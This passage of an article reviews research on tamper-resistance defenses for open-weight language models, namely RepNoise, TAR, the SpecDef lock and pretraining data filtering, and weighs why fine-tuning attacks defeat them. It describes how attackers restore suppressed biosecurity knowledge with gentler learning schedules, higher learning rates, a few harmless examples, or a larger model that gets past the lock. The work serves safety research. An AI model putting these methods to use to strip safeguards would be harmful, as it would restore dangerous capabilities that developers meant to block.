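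The example also fits some methods better than others. Zloczower and colleagues treat a flat stretch of harmful loss as one possible mechanism, not one established for every defense. They note that TAR's objective for refusals doesn't necessarily flatten the harmful loss. In the retest of TAR's biosecurity model, the early gradients were extremely large, and a gentler start helped the attack. If the attacker were stuck on a plateau, the early gradients would be small and a gentler start would hurt the attack.

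### Looking for the flat region

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) examined several defended Llama models to find out what was slowing the attacks. The models had been trained to suppress biosecurity knowledge and included versions with RepNoise and TAR. Domenic Rosati had also led the work on RepNoise.

One possible explanation for the resistance was steep curvature in the loss. Where the slope of the loss changes sharply from one point to the next, a large step overshoots, so the attacker has to use a low learning rate and take many steps. A defense that created this curvature by changing the weights would probably leave unusually large singular values in the weight matrices, meaning that the matrices stretch some inputs unusually strongly. Rosati and colleagues found no meaningful difference in singular values between the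 defended models and the original one, which is good evidence against this explanation for the methods they examined.

The researchers also considered whether the defenses made gradients from small batches unreliable. If so, averaging over more examples should have helped the attacker. For most methods it made little difference, although they don't rule out some effect.

The flatness explanation fit the evidence better. When RepNoise and two other knowledge-removal methods resisted an attack, the gradients became small and the loss stopped changing. But the gradients were often larger than normal at the start of the attack. If flatness caused the resistance, these models must have reached a flat region of the loss after the attack began, unlike the toy model, which starts in one.

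To test the idea, Rosati and colleagues made the loss steeper without changing the models' answers. An attack that had failed to defeat RepNoise in 510 steps now needed about 26. The undefended model also became easier to train, needing 20 steps instead of 100. A steeper loss has much the same effect as a higher learning rate, and in another of the team's experiments, raising the rate alone defeated RepNoise in 40 steps. The test therefore doesn't show whether RepNoise had resisted the attack because of a special flat region or because the learning rate was too low. The test was less conclusive for TAR, where at least one run ruined the model and average accuracy reached only 51%.

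The best-tested explanation applies only to TAR. Qi and colleagues attributed its apparent resistance to the huge early gradients and correctly predicted that a gentler schedule would overcome it. By contrast, the link between harmful answers and drift in a model's representations is still mostly a correlation.

### How much can a defender slow an attack?

Mathematicians have long studied how many steps an optimizer needs, and Rosati and colleagues apply their results to defended models. For a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, the best method that uses only gradients is sure to get within ε of the minimum after about

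√(2L‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε) − 1

steps. Here ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ is the distance from the released weights to the attacker's goal, and L is a limit on the curvature.

A defender could try to increase the distance, but fine-tuning usually starts close to its goal, and earlier attempts to push the weights away from it failed. The defender could also try to trap the attacker at a poor solution, but such traps seem to be rare in large networks and hard to find. The remaining option is to increase L, but the guaranteed number of steps grows only with the square root of L, so making L a hundred times larger makes that number only ten times larger.

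Rosati and colleagues prove that large singular values in the weight matrices can force the curvature up, though how tight this guarantee is depends on how the matrices line up with the rest of the network. A publisher can therefore make a model harder to train by changing its weights without changing its answers. The proof concerns curvature, and the formula for the number of steps is only a worst-case guarantee. A particular attack may finish sooner, so the team also had to show the slowdown by experiment.

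In 2025, Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues proposed using this effect as a lock that makes training too slow and unstable to succeed on any task, in *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*. They compared the lock to digital rights management, where anti-circumvention law backs up the technical barrier.

The 2026 version of the lock is called SpecDef. At a high enough setting, ordinary fine-tuning ruined a Llama model instead of restoring its biosecurity knowledge, at all five learning rates tested. SpecDef changed the model's benchmark scores by no more than one point. But it also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which matters because many people who download open-weight models want to adapt them. It therefore fails the optional trainability condition for immunization.

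The same paper proves a limit on this approach. An attacker who understands the lock can restore fast training by accepting a larger model, and the extra computing resources required grow only linearly with the model's size. In an experiment with a small model, making the lock a hundred times stronger meant the attacker needed a model about ten times the size of the locked one, up from about four times. Each training step then took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. This might discourage someone with one graphics card, but not a well-funded group.

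Rosati and colleagues' proof covers defenses that raise curvature without limit, under assumptions about the network's other components. At one point they write that the result covers any method that tries to maximize the time harmful training takes, but in an appendix they accept that it doesn't rule out existing methods as a class. The narrower claim is safer. RepNoise and TAR don't show the raised curvature that the proof requires, so the theorem doesn't explain why they failed.

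### Removed, or only harder to reach?

If a defense removed harmful information from a model, an attacker would have to teach the model that information again, which could take far more data than getting past a defense that only blocks access to it. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) claimed in *Representation Noising* that RepNoise did remove information, and they looked inside the model for evidence.

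In one experiment, RepNoise gave no protection when it was applied with the earliest layers frozen. Harmfulness after three different attacks was between 0.72 and 0.73 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.08 to 0.12 when every layer could change. The defense evidently has to alter the early layers to work, but this result doesn't show whether it erases anything there.

Oddly, freezing only the last layer let one attack reach 0.67, while freezing a block of late layers that included it held the same attack to 0.13. Chance differences between runs may have been large, as the later retest with shuffled data would suggest.

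Better evidence for removal came from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. Rosati and colleagues gave each model 15,000 examples, half of them unsafe, and trained probes to distinguish the unsafe examples from the safe ones. The probes were significantly less accurate on a RepNoise model than on the original, and harmful fine-tuning did not restore their accuracy. The team concluded that the model had not relearned the information that RepNoise removed.

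This conclusion has problems. The probes measured whether a model represents a text as harmful, not whether it knows how to answer a harmful request. A model could stop clearly distinguishing burglary from carpentry internally and still know how to force a window. A linear probe can also miss information stored in a more complicated form. And if the attack on the RepNoise model had failed, the probe's accuracy would have stayed low whether or not the conclusion was correct, so the useful comparison would be with a model that had started giving harmful answers again. The tests also used an earlier version of RepNoise with a different setting.

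One result in the 2024 paper suggests that the harmful information was still in the model. Before attacking the RepNoise model with 1,000 harmful examples, the team fine-tuned separate copies of it on five harmless tasks. The attack had little effect after four of these tasks, but after the fifth, CACAPO, harmfulness reached 0.27, compared with 0.08 without the harmless training. Rosati and colleagues warned that harmless fine-tuning might undo the defense. Qi and colleagues later undid much of it with 100 harmless examples, which were too few to teach the model the missing answers.

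The same argument applies to TAR, because the chemistry and cybersecurity knowledge it hid sometimes came back after training on harmless biology. For both methods, the evidence suggests that the information became harder to reach rather than being erased, though some details may have been removed.

### Models that never learned the material

Researchers can also compare these defenses with models that lacked the information from the start. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered documents about dangerous biology out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The stronger filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. The filtered models showed no loss of unrelated abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. The team reports that attackers could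 consistently undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking but left out TAR, which was expensive and delicate to train. Rosati and colleagues did include a filtered model alongside TAR and RepNoise in 2026. They counted the training steps that each model needed to exceed 60% on the WMDP biosecurity questions:

| Learning rate | Undefended Llama | RepNoise | TAR | Filtered data |
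|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-6 | 93 | 47% after 510 | 31% after 510 | no result |
| 5e-6 | 30 | 40 | 126 | no result |
| 1e-5 | 20 | 30 | 66 | 48% after 510 |
| 3e-5 | 10 | 33 | 66 | 126 |

At a learning rate of 1e-6, RepNoise and TAR look durable. At 5e-6 and above, the RepNoise model recovered within 40 steps. The TAR model took three to seven times as many steps as the undefended model, which is still a very short delay. The undefended model started at 48%, so some of the steps in every column must reflect new learning or practice with the test, not just the recovery of hidden knowledge.

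The filtered model took longest, as expected if its knowledge was missing. But its margin over TAR at a learning rate of 3e-5 was much smaller than the 10,000-step figure suggests. The two teams used different attacks, and the 60% target was higher than the roughly 50% that O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model reached after pretraining. The filtered model also has a different design from Llama, and 1e-5 is about the lowest rate at which even its unfiltered counterpart learns, so its resistance at that rate may come as much from slow training as from missing knowledge. When Rosati and colleagues averaged the gradients over more examples, the filtered model passed 60% in around 200 steps.

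Filtering pretraining data also has limits as a defense. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, and that no defense they tested withstood an attack combining supplied information with fine-tuning. Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so it can't repair an existing model. It is better suited to blocking requests that require specialist knowledge than the general harmful requests that Vaccine, RepNoise and Booster were meant to resist, because a model can learn to write a threatening letter without specialist documents.
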